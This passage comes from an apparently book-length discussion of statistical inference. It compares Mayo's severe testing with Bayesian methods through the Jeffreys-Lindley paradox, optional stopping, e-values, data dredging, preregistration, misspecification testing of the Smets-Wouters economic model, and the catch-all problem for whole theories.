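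Spanos's main example comes from the statistician Mervyn Stone. A theory predicts that exactly one fifth of certain particle collisions are of type A, and physicists record 106,298 of them among 527,135 collisions. The proportion is 0.20165, which is three standard errors too high, with a p-value of 0.0027. But if the alternative hypothesis spreads its probability evenly from 0 to 1, the Bayes factor is 8.1 in favour of one fifth. Spanos calculates a severity of 0.90 for the claim that the true proportion exceeds 0.20095. Physicists would then have to judge whether a discrepancy of about 0.001 matters.

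He adds that the Bayes factor is misleading, because every proportion from just above 0.2 to 0.2033 fits the data better than 0.2 does, the best of them 89 times better. As with the tea taster's 18 cups, a narrower alternative would reverse the Bayesian conclusion. If the alternative again spread its probability evenly, but only over proportions from 0.195 to 0.205, the Bayes factor would be about 12 in favor of the alternative. A physicist who expected any departure from 0.2 to be small would have good reason to choose the narrower range, but would have to choose it before seeing the data.

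Spanos is less convincing when he says that Lindley's result assumes the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes only that the result stays at two standard errors as the sample grows, and *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* observes that it can't stay there indefinitely if the null hypothesis is false. If the water were half a degree too warm, the sample mean would typically be five standard errors above 150 with 10,000 readings and 50 standard errors above it with a million. If a million readings give a sample mean only two standard errors from 150, the true mean is extremely close to 150. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) accordingly treats the growing Bayes factor as a sign that the method converges on the truth.

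The two sides therefore agree about the temperature to within a few hundredths of a degree. Their disagreement about whether it is exactly 150 depends on the "spike", the half of the prior probability placed on that value. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that the paradox disappears if an interval replaces the exact value. Without the spike, a Bayesian with a million readings is 98% sure that the mean is above 150, which matches the severity of that claim, and practically certain that it is within a tenth of a degree of 150.

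Jeffreys introduced the spike so that an exact law of nature could become probable. According to *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (2023), he also held that the cut-off, in standard errors, should change as samples grow. Mayo objects that the spike protects the null hypothesis and lets real discrepancies go undetected. With a million readings, the sample mean has to be about 3.7 standard errors from 150 before the Bayes factor counts against 150. If the true mean were 150.03 degrees, the sample mean would fall short of that threshold 76% of the time. Mayo is right about the error rate, although an excess of 0.03 degrees would not matter at the plant.

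A spike makes sense for a theory like Einstein's, which predicts one exact value and could be exactly right, but it makes little sense for an epidemic model, whose forecasts nobody expects to be perfect. Someone relying on such a model needs to know how large its errors could be, and a Bayes factor for "no error at all" doesn't measure that. Both a severe test and a posterior distribution without a spike can set an upper limit on the error under the conditions tested.

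## Whether stopping rules and searching the data change the evidence

Suppose the tea taster gets nine cups right and three wrong, and the last cup is one of the wrong ones. The experimenter may have planned to pour twelve cups, or to keep pouring until she made her third mistake. Under the first plan, a guesser would do at least this well 7.3% of the time. Under the second, a guesser would last for twelve cups or more only 3.3% of the time. A tester working at the 5% level therefore rejects guessing only under the second plan, although her answers are the same under both.

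A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion under both plans. The probability of the result is

P(result; θ) = K · θ⁹ · (1 − θ)³

where K is 220 if the experimenter planned twelve cups and 55 if the plan was to stop at the third mistake. K doesn't depend on θ, so it cancels when one hypothesis is compared with another. The Bayes factor for skill (θ = 3/4) against guessing is 4.8 either way.

This is an instance of the *likelihood principle*, the rule that all the evidence in the data about a hypothesis is contained in the likelihoods of the observed data. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version, results from two experiments provide the same evidence about a parameter if their likelihoods are proportional for every value of the parameter. The principle follows from Bayes' theorem. Van Dongen and colleagues explain that many Bayesians conclude from the principle that severity should play no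 role in judging a finished experiment, because severity depends on results that did not occur.

Condition S2 concerns how often the test result would have agreed less well with the claim if the claim were false. That frequency depends on what other results were possible, which in turn depends on when the experimenter planned to stop. The claim that the student does better than a guesser has a severity of 0.93 if the plan was to stop after twelve cups and 0.97 if the plan was to stop at the third mistake. A severe tester who doesn't know the plan cannot choose between these figures.

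### Looking until the result is significant

The difference is small for the tea taster but can be large in a clinical trial, where researchers may test the results repeatedly as patients come in. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how often such repeated tests give a significant result by chance, and whether the problem becomes noticeable only after very many tests. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives figures for a trial of two equally good treatments, with a test at the 5% level after each equal-sized batch of patients.

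| Number of looks at the data | Probability of at least one significant result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% |

The last row reflects a point that Savage and two colleagues made in 1963. Someone who keeps sampling until the result is significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Each time the sample grows tenfold, the new data swamp the old, so the average has a nearly fresh chance of landing two standard errors from its true value. There is no limit to the number of these chances, but reaching significance may take a very long time. After 1,000 looks, 47% of such trials would still not have reached it.

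Error statisticians allow repeated looks at the data but require the researcher to adjust for them. In 1974 Klim McPherson published a table of stricter thresholds for doctors. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, a trial with ten looks keeps its overall error rate at 5% by using a threshold of 1.07% at each look. Without that adjustment, a result that just reaches the 5% level in such a trial supports a difference between the treatments with a severity of about 0.81 rather than 0.95.

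### Why Bayesians ignore the stopping rule

Savage and his colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact and held that the data provide the same evidence as if the researcher had planned that sample size from the start. The decision to stop depends only on data the researcher has already seen, so it has the same probability under every hypothesis and cancels, like K in the tea test. If the stopping rule mattered, two researchers with identical data would have to report different evidence because of what each had intended to do next. The epidemiologist Steven Goodman wrote in 1999 that adjusting for "considerations that have nothing to do with the data defies scientific sense".

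Bayesians can also point out that stopping early doesn't make their probabilities wrong by their own standard. Suppose one student in three has the skill, as the prior assumes. Then among students for whom a Bayesian stops at a posterior probability of 79%, the proportion with the skill is also 79%, whatever the stopping rule.

There is a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior, too. Suppose an experimenter keeps pouring tea for a guesser until the Bayes factor for skill reaches 20. Consider every sequence of answers that ends when the Bayes factor first reaches 20. Each sequence is at least 20 times as probable for a skilled taster as for a guesser. For a skilled taster, the probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1, so for a guesser they add up to at most 1/20. In general, if H₀ is true,

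P(the Bayes factor against H₀ ever reaches c; H₀) ≤ 1/c

The experimenter therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever misleading anyone to this degree, however long the experiment runs. *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* applies the same result to reviewers who add each new study to a running total and may stop at any time.

Mayo accepts this bound for two exact hypotheses specified in advance but says that it fails for hypotheses that cover a range of values. She is only partly right, because the bound still holds when a Bayesian tests an exact null hypothesis against a range of alternatives with weights fixed beforehand. Averaging over those alternatives gives a single probability distribution, so the same proof applies. The Bayesian at the water plant, for example, put half the prior probability on exactly 150 degrees. For a Bayes factor of 20 against 150, the sample mean must lie 3.3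 standard errors from 150 with 100 readings, 3.9 with 10,000 and 4.5 with a million. Because the required distance rises with the sample size, repeated looks at the data do little harm.

The guarantee fails if the null hypothesis covers a range, because it then holds only on average over that range. It also fails for a flat prior over all temperatures, which is not a true probability distribution because its total is infinite. With that prior, a sample mean two standard errors from 150 puts 150 just outside the Bayesian's 95% interval. If 150 is the true temperature, a Bayesian who keeps sampling until this happens is certain to end up with an interval that excludes it. Mayo credits the observation to Peter Armitage, who made it in 1962, and notes that some leading Bayesians concede it.

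### A trial that finds its hypothesis in the data

The guarantee also requires that nobody choose the hypothesis after seeing the results. In *Auditing* (2018), a chapter of her book on severe testing, Mayo imagines a drug company run by a Dr Hack. His randomised trial shows no significant benefit on any of ten outcomes chosen in advance, and the p-value for the main one is 0.52. He tells his analyst to keep dividing the patients into subgroups until one shows a benefit, and announces that the drug works, without mentioning the search.

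Suppose the analyst compares 20 separate groups of patients and the drug does nothing for any of them. The probability that at least one comparison is significant at the 5% level is

1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 64%

The sociologist Hanan Selvin made this calculation in 1957. Dr Hack's p-value describes how often one comparison chosen in advance would mislead, but he searched 20 comparisons.

Bayes factors do not remove the problem. Suppose the drug looks best among men over 60, who did 2.5 standard errors better than untreated men of that age. If Dr Hack picks the effect size that best fits this group, the data are about 23 times as probable under that effect as under no effect. With equal priors, the posterior probability of the effect is 96%. If the hypothesis had been fixed in advance, a useless drug would have at most a 1 in 23 chance, or 4%, of producing a Bayes factor this large. But it has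 a 12% chance of producing one somewhere among 20 groups, and a 46% chance among 100. Mayo argues that any hypothesis a researcher finds by searching the data for a significance test can also go into a Bayes factor, and that someone who regards error rates as irrelevant has no grounds for objecting.

She finds the same inconsistency in complaints about replication. Critics of significance tests say that small p-values are too easy to get, yet researchers who repeat a study to a fixed plan struggle to get them. She thinks this shows that unreported searching is to blame. The dispute has also come up in court. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court, Rothman, Lash and Schachtman argued in 2013 that scientists had not settled whether or how to adjust for multiple tests.

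Mayo accepts some searches, such as looking through many people's DNA for a match to a crime-scene sample, because that search is unlikely to match the wrong person.

### Low priors for dredged hypotheses

Bayesians usually answer that a claim like Dr Hack's was improbable to begin with. If the prior probability that the drug helps only men over 60 was 1%, a Bayes factor of 23 raises it to 19%.

Mayo replies that the problem lies in the test. Searching the data makes the test less able to reveal an error, whether or not the claim is believable. The claim that a drug helps older men might be quite plausible, but it would still be poorly tested if the analyst would have reported whichever group came out best. She adds that lowering a prior because of how someone ran the experiment breaks the Bayesians' own rules. The Bayesian Dennis Lindley asked in 1972 why anyone's knowledge of a quantity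 should depend on the experiment used to measure it.

But there is a better Bayesian answer, which doesn't change any prior after the event. Before the trial, a Bayesian could give a probability of one half to the drug doing nothing, and divide the other half equally among the 20 groups, on the assumption that it helps exactly one of them by a stated amount. The Bayes factor for "it helps someone" is then the average of the 20 separate Bayes factors. One of these is 23, if the stated amount happens to match the result for men over 60. If the drug is useless, the other 19 will average about 0.5, and the overall figure will be about

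(23 + 19 × 0.5) / 20 ≈ 1.6

The probability that the drug helps anyone rises from 50% to only about 62%. This analysis corrects for the search without using an error rate, but it requires the results for all 20 groups. The likelihood principle applies to all the data, so Dr Hack cannot use it to justify hiding the other 19 results. A reader who sees only the best group should ask how probable it was that Dr Hack would find something to report.

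Mayo's objection still applies to the way people often use Bayes factors, because the Bayes factor of 23 for an effect in older men over no effect is the same whether the analyst looked at one group or 20. She wants a method that requires analysts to correct for the search. Bayes' theorem requires this only of an analyst who wrote down all 20 possibilities and their priors before looking.

### Evidence that survives optional stopping

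E-values, described earlier as the payouts from bets against a hypothesis, build the correction for the stopping rule into the measure of evidence. The tea test shows how they work.

Someone who doubts that the student is guessing starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each cup. A right answer multiplies the money by 1.5, and a wrong one halves it. If she is guessing, the two are equally probable and the bet is fair:

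½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1

After five right answers, the bettor has 1.5⁵ dollars, or $7.59. This equals the Bayes factor from the original tea test, which was rounded to 7.6, because each bet multiplies the bettor's money by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/2, or 1.5, for a right answer and 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 0.5, for a wrong one.

No stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average. If the student is guessing, a bettor who starts with $1 and plans to stop at $20 still has an average payout of at most $1, and so reaches $20 at most one time in 20. A tester who rejects guessing at $20 therefore has a type I error rate of at most 5%, however often they look and for whatever reason they stop. Grünwald and his colleagues call tests with this property *safe*. If a trial ends with a payout of $8, other researchers can decide to run another because the result looked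 promising, and multiply the two payouts. With ordinary p-values, choosing to continue for that reason would invalidate the error rate.

The bettor may also change the odds as results come in, for example by betting more cautiously after the student makes several mistakes. The only requirements are that each bet is fixed before she tastes the next cup and would be fair if she were guessing. So the bettor can improve the alternative hypothesis as data accumulate, which the original bound for two fixed hypotheses didn't allow.

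With this freedom, the bettor can need more right answers than the ordinary test requires. Five right answers out of five are significant at the 5% level in the ordinary test, but they leave the bettor with $7.59, well short of $20. Reaching $20 takes eight in a row. Over a longer experiment, the disadvantage can be modest. An ordinary test with 23 cups, which requires at least 16 right answers, has a 5% type I error rate and detects a student with θ = 3/4 80% of the time. The bettor will eventually detect every such student, after about 24 cups on average, though some students may have to drink many more.

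E-values nearly settle the practical dispute over optional stopping. When the null hypothesis is exact and the alternative is fixed in advance, the Bayes factor is an e-value, so a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule and an error statistician can accept the result. The two also agree about Dr Hack's search. The average payout from 20 bets, each fair if the drug is useless, is the payout from a fair bet, so the Bayesian's figure of 1.6 is also an e-value, and an error statistician would call it negligible evidence. The figure of 23 isn't an e-value if Dr Hack chose the group after seeing the results.

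The reconciliation doesn't apply to every Bayes factor. If the null hypothesis covers a range of values, a bet has to be fair or unfavourable at every value in the range, whereas a Bayes factor averages over them. Even when the two sides agree on the number, they can give different reasons for trusting it. E-values don't vindicate the likelihood principle, because one can't tell whether a bet was fair without considering the results that didn't happen.

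### When severity fails to converge

Mayo insists that researchers account for early stopping, but Corey Yanofsky, a Bayesian data scientist, found that doing so creates a problem for severity. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) includes his summary. Severity matches a Bayesian posterior probability in Mayo's worked examples, so Yanofsky looked for a case in which the two differ, and chose trials in which researchers check the data partway through and may stop early. In some of these designs, there is a real chance that severity never settles on the true value, however much data the researchers collect.

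For example, suppose the water plant's staff take 100 readings and stop if the mean is 152 degrees or more. Otherwise they go on to a million readings. The true mean is 152, so there is an even chance that they go on. Suppose they do, and the million readings average 152.00 with a standard error of 0.01. The water is then obviously above 151 degrees.

To calculate the severity of that claim, the staff must decide which results would have agreed with it less well. Statisticians who analyse such trials usually count a stop at an early look as more extreme than any result at a later one. If the true mean were 151, the staff would have stopped at the first look 16% of the time. All those results count as agreeing better with "above 151" than the million readings do, so the severity is only 0.84. For "above 151.9" it is 0.54, although the sample mean is ten standard errors above 151.9. More readings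 at the second stage would not change either figure.

The earlier defence of severity against Glymour was that it converges on the right answer as the sample grows. That therefore holds for samples of fixed size but not for every sequential design. The problem seems to be how results are ranked. A mean of 152 from 100 readings supports "above 151" much less strongly than the same mean from a million. If the staff ranked results by their distance from 151 in standard errors, the severity in this example would be practically 1. But Yanofsky reports that the other rankings in the literature can fail too, and Mayo has not said which one severity requires.

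### Plans that researchers may change

To judge whether researchers searched their data, readers need to know the original plan. Many researchers now *preregister* their studies by filing a dated record of their hypotheses and methods before they begin. The psychologist Daniël Lakens has defended the practice by arguing that it lets others judge how severe a test was. If a researcher registers three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that succeeded, readers can see that the error rate was 14%.

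Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, agrees that preregistration works when researchers treat the plan as fixed. But its supporters often describe it as "a plan, not a prison". A researcher may plan to compare two groups with Student's t-test, which assumes equal variances, and switch to Welch's t-test after finding that the variances differ. Error rates describe how a method would perform over many repetitions, and other samples would have called for other changes that nobody listed. Rubin concludes that the error rate rises by an unknown amount, even in a study where the researcher happened to follow the plan. Calculating the error rate only for the test that was used doesn't help, because that test might also have needed changing in a repetition.

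Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. Rubin cites surveys that found at least one departure in 59% to 93% of preregistered studies in psychology and in 84% in neuroscience. Across five fields, the average was about three quarters.

Rubin calculates the inflation by treating each permitted change as an extra test, as if the researcher ran both t-tests and rejected the null hypothesis if either was significant. But a researcher who switches because of unequal variation runs only one test on each sample. If each test is wrong 5% of the time on the samples where the researcher would use it, the whole procedure is also wrong 5% of the time. The error rate goes up when the choice of test is linked to which one gives the desired result. Rubin is right, however, that nobody can calculate an error rate for unspecified changes.

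Rubin also argues that preregistration is irrelevant to severity as Popper defined it. Popper compared the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge with its probability given background knowledge alone. This comparison doesn't depend on how a researcher selected the evidence. On this view, if Dr Hack claims only that the drug helps men over 60, his tests on other groups have no bearing on the claim, and criticism from other scientists will correct his bias. But they can correct it only if they know about the other tests, because readers who see just the successful comparison cannot tell that a useless drug had a 64% chance of producing one.

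Mayo holds that a test has low severity if nobody can work out its error probabilities. That is too harsh when a researcher changed the plan openly and for a stated reason. The researcher can report the t-tests under both the original and the changed plan, and if the results agree, the change did not produce the finding.

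## Checking the assumptions of the statistical model itself

A researcher who switches to Welch's t-test after finding unequal variances has checked an assumption of the statistical model. Every severity and posterior probability calculated so far depends on such assumptions and can be badly wrong if they are false.

At the water plant, the staff assumed that their 100 readings were independent. Suppose they took them in quick succession, so that a warm reading tended to follow a warm reading. Let ρ be the correlation between neighbouring readings, ρ² the correlation between readings two steps apart, and so on. For a long series, the standard error of the mean is then approximately

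(σ/√n) × √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.8 this is about three times the figure the staff used, and their 100 readings contain about as much information on the mean as 12 independent ones. The table shows what happens if they ignore the correlation and test at the 5% level whether the water is above 150 degrees.

| Correlation between neighbouring readings | Actual probability of a type I error | Actual severity for "above 150" if the sample mean is 152 |
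| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 9% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.69 |

Collecting more data does not help: with 10,000 readings and a correlation of 0.8, the error rate is still 29%. Bayesians have the same problem. Someone with a flat prior who assumes independence will be 98% sure that the water is above 150, when the correct figure is 75%. Spanos (2009), in *Statistical Misspecification and the Reliability of Inference*, derives the actual error probabilities of the ordinary t-test under this kind of dependence.

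Ignoring a trend can distort the results even more. *Statistical Model Validation* (Spanos, 2023) describes a simulation with 10,000 artificial data sets in which y depended on x with a slope of 0.5 and also rose steadily over time. A regression that left out the trend attributed the trend's effect to x and estimated a slope of nearly 2. A test at the 5% level rejected the true slope every time. It rejected the true intercept 77% of the time with 50 observations and 97% with 100. Yet with 100 observations the regression seemed to explain over 99% of the variation in y, compared with 25% when there was no trend and the model was correct.

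### From the list of assumptions to a new model

*Misspecification testing* starts with a list of everything the statistical model assumes about the data. Mayo and Spanos identify four assumptions behind a test like the one at the water plant. The readings follow a normal distribution, they are independent, and both their mean and their variance stay constant while the staff are sampling. Textbooks often state these assumptions for an unobservable "error term", which makes it easy to overlook that the mean and variance must stay constant.

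In *Methodology in Practice*, Mayo and Spanos (2004) demonstrate the remaining steps on a regression. An imaginary economist finds a "secret variable" x that seems to predict the population of the United States almost perfectly. For the 35 years from 1955 to 1989, the population in millions is close to 167.1 + 1.907x. The fit accounts for 99.5% of the variation, and the slope is 79.5 standard errors from zero.

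They first test whether the *residuals*, the gaps between the actual and fitted values, look random. The *runs test* records only whether each residual is higher or lower than the one before, and counts the unbroken sequences of rises or falls. A random series of 35 values has (2 × 35 − 1)/3 = 23 runs on average. The residuals have 18, and a random series has 18 or fewer only about 2% of the time. The test doesn't assume a normal distribution or anything about whether x predicts population, but it can't show whether the fault is dependence, a change over time, or both.

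Economists often go straight to a remedy. The Durbin–Watson test, the usual test for dependence, checks whether each error is correlated with the previous one. It detects a correlation here, so the economist adds that correlation to the model. The new model passes a second Durbin–Watson test, and the slope is still 51 standard errors from zero. Mayo and Spanos call this reasoning a fallacy because evidence against independence is not evidence for one particular kind of dependence, and the second test could not have revealed the other kinds.

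The real problem, visible when the two series are plotted against time, is that both rise throughout the period. Subtracting the trend leaves slow cycles, which suggest that each year's value depends on earlier years. Once the cycles are also removed, nothing in the plots suggests a departure from normality. Mayo and Spanos therefore respecify the model to include a trend and the previous two years' values of both variables. They treat the new model as only a candidate until they have tested its assumptions too, and it passes those tests.

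Only now do they return to the economist's question. In the new model, x and its earlier values add nothing to the prediction (p = 0.82), so they drop out and leave

yₜ = 17.1 + 0.217t + 1.475yₜ₋₁ − 0.572yₜ₋₂

where yₜ is the population in year t of the series. The secret variable was the number of pairs of shoes owned by Spanos's grandmother.

Misspecification can also produce a false replication. Spanos compares two data sets of 100 observations with nearly identical means, 3.21 and 3.28, and similar standard errors. The first has 50 runs, close to the expected number of about 51, but the second has only 32, which is 4.5 standard deviations too few. The second standard error is therefore unreliable, so the second result cannot confirm the first.

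### Statistical adequacy and the truth of a theory

A model is *statistically adequate* if its probabilistic assumptions hold, at least approximately, for the data in question. Its calculated error probabilities are then close to the actual ones, so investigators can use it to test other claims. A statistically adequate model can still be a poor account of the phenomenon. The final population model, for example, leaves out births, deaths and immigration, so it would be unsuitable for predicting the effect of a new immigration law.

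A close fit doesn't establish that the model is adequate either, as the shoe example shows. Spanos (2019), in *Foundational Issues in Statistical Modeling*, argues that goodness of fit and predictive success are neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable inference.

The statistician Christian Hennig has asked whether a model's assumptions must be fulfilled and whether anyone can check that they are. Spanos (2021), in *Modeling vs. Inference in frequentist statistics*, answers both questions with an emphatic yes. That is too strong if "fulfilled" means exactly true, since a large enough sample will reveal some departure from almost any model. Mayo and Spanos ask only for approximate truth and accept that some violations do little harm. At the water plant, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the severity for "above 150" from 0.98 to 0.95, which would hardly change anyone's decision, but a correlation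 of 0.8 would change it. The size of the departure therefore matters, and a p-value from a misspecification test does not measure it.

### The Smets–Wouters model of the US economy

In 2007 the economists Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published a model of the US economy that became a standard example of a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Such models derive the behaviour of a whole economy from assumptions about households, firms and the central bank, and add random shocks, for example to productivity or monetary policy. The Smets-Wouters model has 36 free parameters, which economists estimate from seven quarterly series: consumption, investment, output, wages, hours worked, inflation and the interest rate.

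Poudyal and Spanos (2022), in *Model Validation and DSGE Modeling*, set the economics aside at first and tested the statistical model it implies, a *vector autoregression*. This model predicts each of seven data series from recent values of all seven and assumes normally distributed errors. They tested its assumptions one series at a time. They then replaced it with a version based on Student's t distribution, which makes extreme values more common and lets the variance depend on earlier data, and tested that too. The table shows how many of the seven series failed each of their tests at the 5% level.

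| Assumption tested | Failures, normal model | Failures, Student's t model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relations between the series are linear | 0 | 1 |
| The model captures how averages depend on the past | 1 | 0 |
| Average relations are constant over time | 0 | 0 |
| The variance varies with the predicted values only as assumed | 2 | 0 |
| The model captures how the variance depends on the past | 1 | 0 |
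| The variance is otherwise constant over time | 4 | 2 |
| The errors have the assumed distribution | 5 | 0 |
| Total out of 49 | 13 | 3 |

If all the assumptions were true, 49 tests at the 5% level would produce two or three failures on average. The normal model fails 13, and the Student's t model fails about as many as would be expected by chance.

Poudyal and Spanos conclude that inferences drawn directly from the original model, including its simulations of economic policy, are unreliable. They want economists to start from the Student's t model and use it to test the restrictions that the theory imposes. A vector autoregression with two lags has 105 coefficients for its averages alone, and a theory with 36 parameters restricts them to certain combinations. Poudyal and Spanos also use the Student's t model to ask whether the data can determine the theory's "deep" parameters, such as those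 describing households' preferences. They count the failure to determine these parameters among the main weaknesses of DSGE models, along with poor forecasts.

Their results don't undermine all of the model's conclusions equally. Most of the failures concern the variance and distribution of the errors, while the average relations between the series passed almost every test. This fits a result in *Fitting Dynamically Misspecified Models* (2024), which estimates the model without assuming it is correct. Its parameter estimates are similar to the usual Bayesian ones, but its standard errors are almost always larger than those calculated by assuming the model is correct. The pattern of failures also helps explain why Qu and Tkachenko (2023), whose tests target the model's steady state and dynamics, did not reject the model.

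Passing such tests is weak support for the theory if the model would have seemed to fit almost any data. McDonald and Shalizi (2022), in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*, randomly swapped the model's seven data series, so that it might receive hours worked in place of inflation. The fit was often only slightly worse, and in a large share of cases it improved, even on data not used for fitting. They also generated data from the model itself and found that even centuries of it would not be enough to estimate the model's parameters well. Dmitriev and Atolia (2021) tested whether the model's conclusions changed when it was given simulated data in which they had broken the original causal structure, and the model failed.

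These experiments damage the economic theory more than the failures of normality do. When normality fails, a Student's t distribution can correct the error probabilities. But if the model fits about as well when data on hours worked are substituted for the inflation data, its good fit to the real series is no evidence that it describes how inflation works.

### An endless regress, and using the data twice

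Critics argue that checking a model's assumptions can never end, because each test has assumptions of its own. Spanos replies that calculating a misspecification test's false-alarm rate requires no assumptions beyond those of the model under test. For example, if the residuals have far fewer runs than expected under the model, either something improbable has happened or at least one of the model's assumptions is false.

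This answers the objection when a model fails a test, but a pass is harder to interpret. The chance of detecting a fault depends on the fault and on whether the other assumptions hold. Mayo and Spanos accept that a pass rules out only the departures the test could detect. They recommend combining tests that rely on different assumptions, for the same reason Mayo weighed herself on several scales. The regress then stops in practice, though a departure nobody thought to look for may remain.

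Critics also object that misspecification testing uses the same data to check a model and to draw conclusions from it, which looks like data dredging. For many common models, there is a mathematical answer. The probability of the data splits into two independent factors:

f(x; θ) ∝ f(s; θ) · f(r)

At the water plant, s consists of the sample mean and standard deviation, and r consists of the residuals divided by that standard deviation. If every reading were three degrees higher, the mean would rise by three degrees but r would stay the same. The staff can therefore look for patterns in r without learning anything about the temperature. If the model is correct, testing the mean only on samples that pass such a check does not change the test's error rate.

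The answer doesn't cover a wrong model that passes its checks. Suppose neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.2. With 100 readings, a test for correlation at the 5% level will miss it about half the time, and the staff will then use a temperature test with a 9% error rate, believing it is 5%. Spanos therefore regards a missed fault as worse than a false alarm, which an investigator can correct when respecifying the model.

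It doesn't cover respecification either. An investigator who tries several models and keeps the first to pass has used the data to choose the model, and so faces the difficulty Rubin raised about flexible research plans. *Assessing Specification Tests* uses simulations to illustrate the limits of specification tests in such searches. In 2004 Mayo and Spanos conceded that much more needed to be said about when the charge of double counting is justified. Testing the final model on new data avoids the problem, but macroeconomists have to wait years for enough new data.

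### Bayesian models that can fail

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among the hypotheses in a model and can't show that the whole model is wrong. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi, in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), argue that Bayesians should therefore test their models, much as Popper wanted. They treat the prior as another assumption that can be wrong, and they don't try to calculate the probability that a model is true.

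Their main tool is the *posterior predictive check*. The analyst fits the model, draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, and uses each draw to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one. If the simulated data differ systematically from the real data in some respect T, the model has failed in that respect. The usual summary is

p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y)

where y is the real data and y_rep a simulated data set. Suppose the water plant's staff fit a model with independent readings to data in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.8. Nearly all the simulated sets will have a correlation within 0.2 of zero, so the check exposes the false assumption at once.

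Faust and Gupta, in *Posterior Predictive Analysis for Evaluating DSGE Models*, applied posterior predictive checks to the Smets–Wouters model and found previously unrecognised properties that they thought could matter to policymakers. They see the method as a way to find a flawed model's strengths and weaknesses, both to improve it and to decide how to use it in the meantime. Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, want analysts to justify their assumptions from past data where they can, and to state them so that enough future data could test them.

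Like severe testing, this approach requires checks that a model could fail. But some posterior predictive checks are impossible to fail. If the staff use a flat prior and choose the sample mean as T, the simulated means will centre on the observed mean whatever the readings were, so p will always be 0.5. Under Mayo's weak principle, passing such a check is no evidence for the model.

Less extreme cases show that p is not an error probability either. Suppose the prior puts the mean temperature at 150 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and 100 independent readings average 155. Before fitting, the model gives a mean of at least 155 a probability of 0.02%. Fitting moves the estimate to 152.5, and the posterior predictive p-value is 2%, a hundred times larger, because the model has already been fitted to the data used to test it. A severe tester could correct this by simulating the whole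 procedure, including the fitting, to find how often a correct model gives a p-value as low as 2%, which in this example is 0.02% of the time.

The two approaches also differ over what to do with a model that passes. Mayo and Spanos use it to calculate severities, whereas Gelman and Shalizi use its posterior distribution, which still depends on the prior. Dependence on the prior matters most for parameters like the deep ones in the Smets–Wouters model. If two values of a parameter lead to the same predictions, the data cannot distinguish between them, and any difference in their posterior probabilities comes entirely from the prior. A posterior predictive check cannot show that the prior gives more weight to the wrong value, and the claim that one of the values is right cannot pass a severe test on those data.

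## Whether a whole theory can be severely tested or only its parts

In the Smets–Wouters model, the rivals that cannot be distinguished using the data are different values of a parameter, and an economist can list them. A broad theory such as general relativity also has rivals that nobody has thought of yet.

### The catch-all

At the water plant, the statistical model covers every way a claim about the mean temperature could be false, so the staff can calculate how severely the claim has been tested. General relativity, however, is false if any other account of gravity is true, including any that nobody has formulated. Philosophers call the hypothesis that none of the theories under consideration is true the *catch-all*. Nobody can work out what unformulated theories predict, so nobody can calculate the probability that condition S2 requires.

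Mayo (2010), in *Learning from Error*, quotes the philosopher John Earman, who wrote that physicists in 1919 could not be confident that no unexplored rival theory of gravity made the same prediction for the bending of light.

Bayesians need two numbers for the catch-all, a prior probability and a probability for the data. Suppose that before the eclipse a physicist gave Einstein's theory a probability of 20%, Newton's 50% and the catch-all 30%. The result from the 4-inch telescope practically eliminated Newton's theory, which leaves

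P(Einstein | result) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3r)

where r is the probability of the result under the catch-all divided by its probability under Einstein's theory. If r is 1/100, Einstein's theory ends up with a probability of 98.5%. If r is 1, it ends up with 40%. If the catch-all consisted entirely of a theory predicting 2.1 arcseconds, r would be 1.8 and the answer 27%. The physicist has no basis for choosing r and not much for the 30%.

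Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, finds a similar difficulty in coin tossing. Mayo gives no general way to calculate the probability of the data if a hypothesis is false, and Dale sees no clear way to combine all the alternatives into one distribution without something like a Bayesian prior. The hypothesis that a coin always lands heads cannot pass a severe test, for the same reason as the claim that the water is at exactly 152 degrees. Even 1,000 heads in a row would not be enough, because a coin with a 99.99% chance of heads would produce the same run about 90% of the time.

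Dale proposes to count the possible sequences that a hypothesis rules out, without using probabilities. Ten heads in a row would then be a severe test of "always heads", which rules out 1,023 of the 1,024 possible sequences. But a coin with a 99% chance of heads would pass that test 90% of the time. A severe tester does better to make a weaker claim. After 1,000 heads in a row, the claim that the chance of heads is above 99.7% has a severity of 0.95. The tester can weaken the claim this way because every alternative is a number between 0 and 1, which is not true of theories of gravity in general.

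### The objection that no theory can pass

Laudan (1997), in *How about Bust?*, argued that Mayo faced the same problem as the Bayesians, although he shared her low opinion of their methods. She had answered that the eclipse was a severe test of a claim about how far light bends, but not of general relativity. Laudan thought this changed the subject, because physicists wanted to know whether to trust general relativity, and they can't infer from a result about light bending what to think about gravitational waves or black holes. He also complained that, under Mayo's account, a theory earns no credit for how much it explains.

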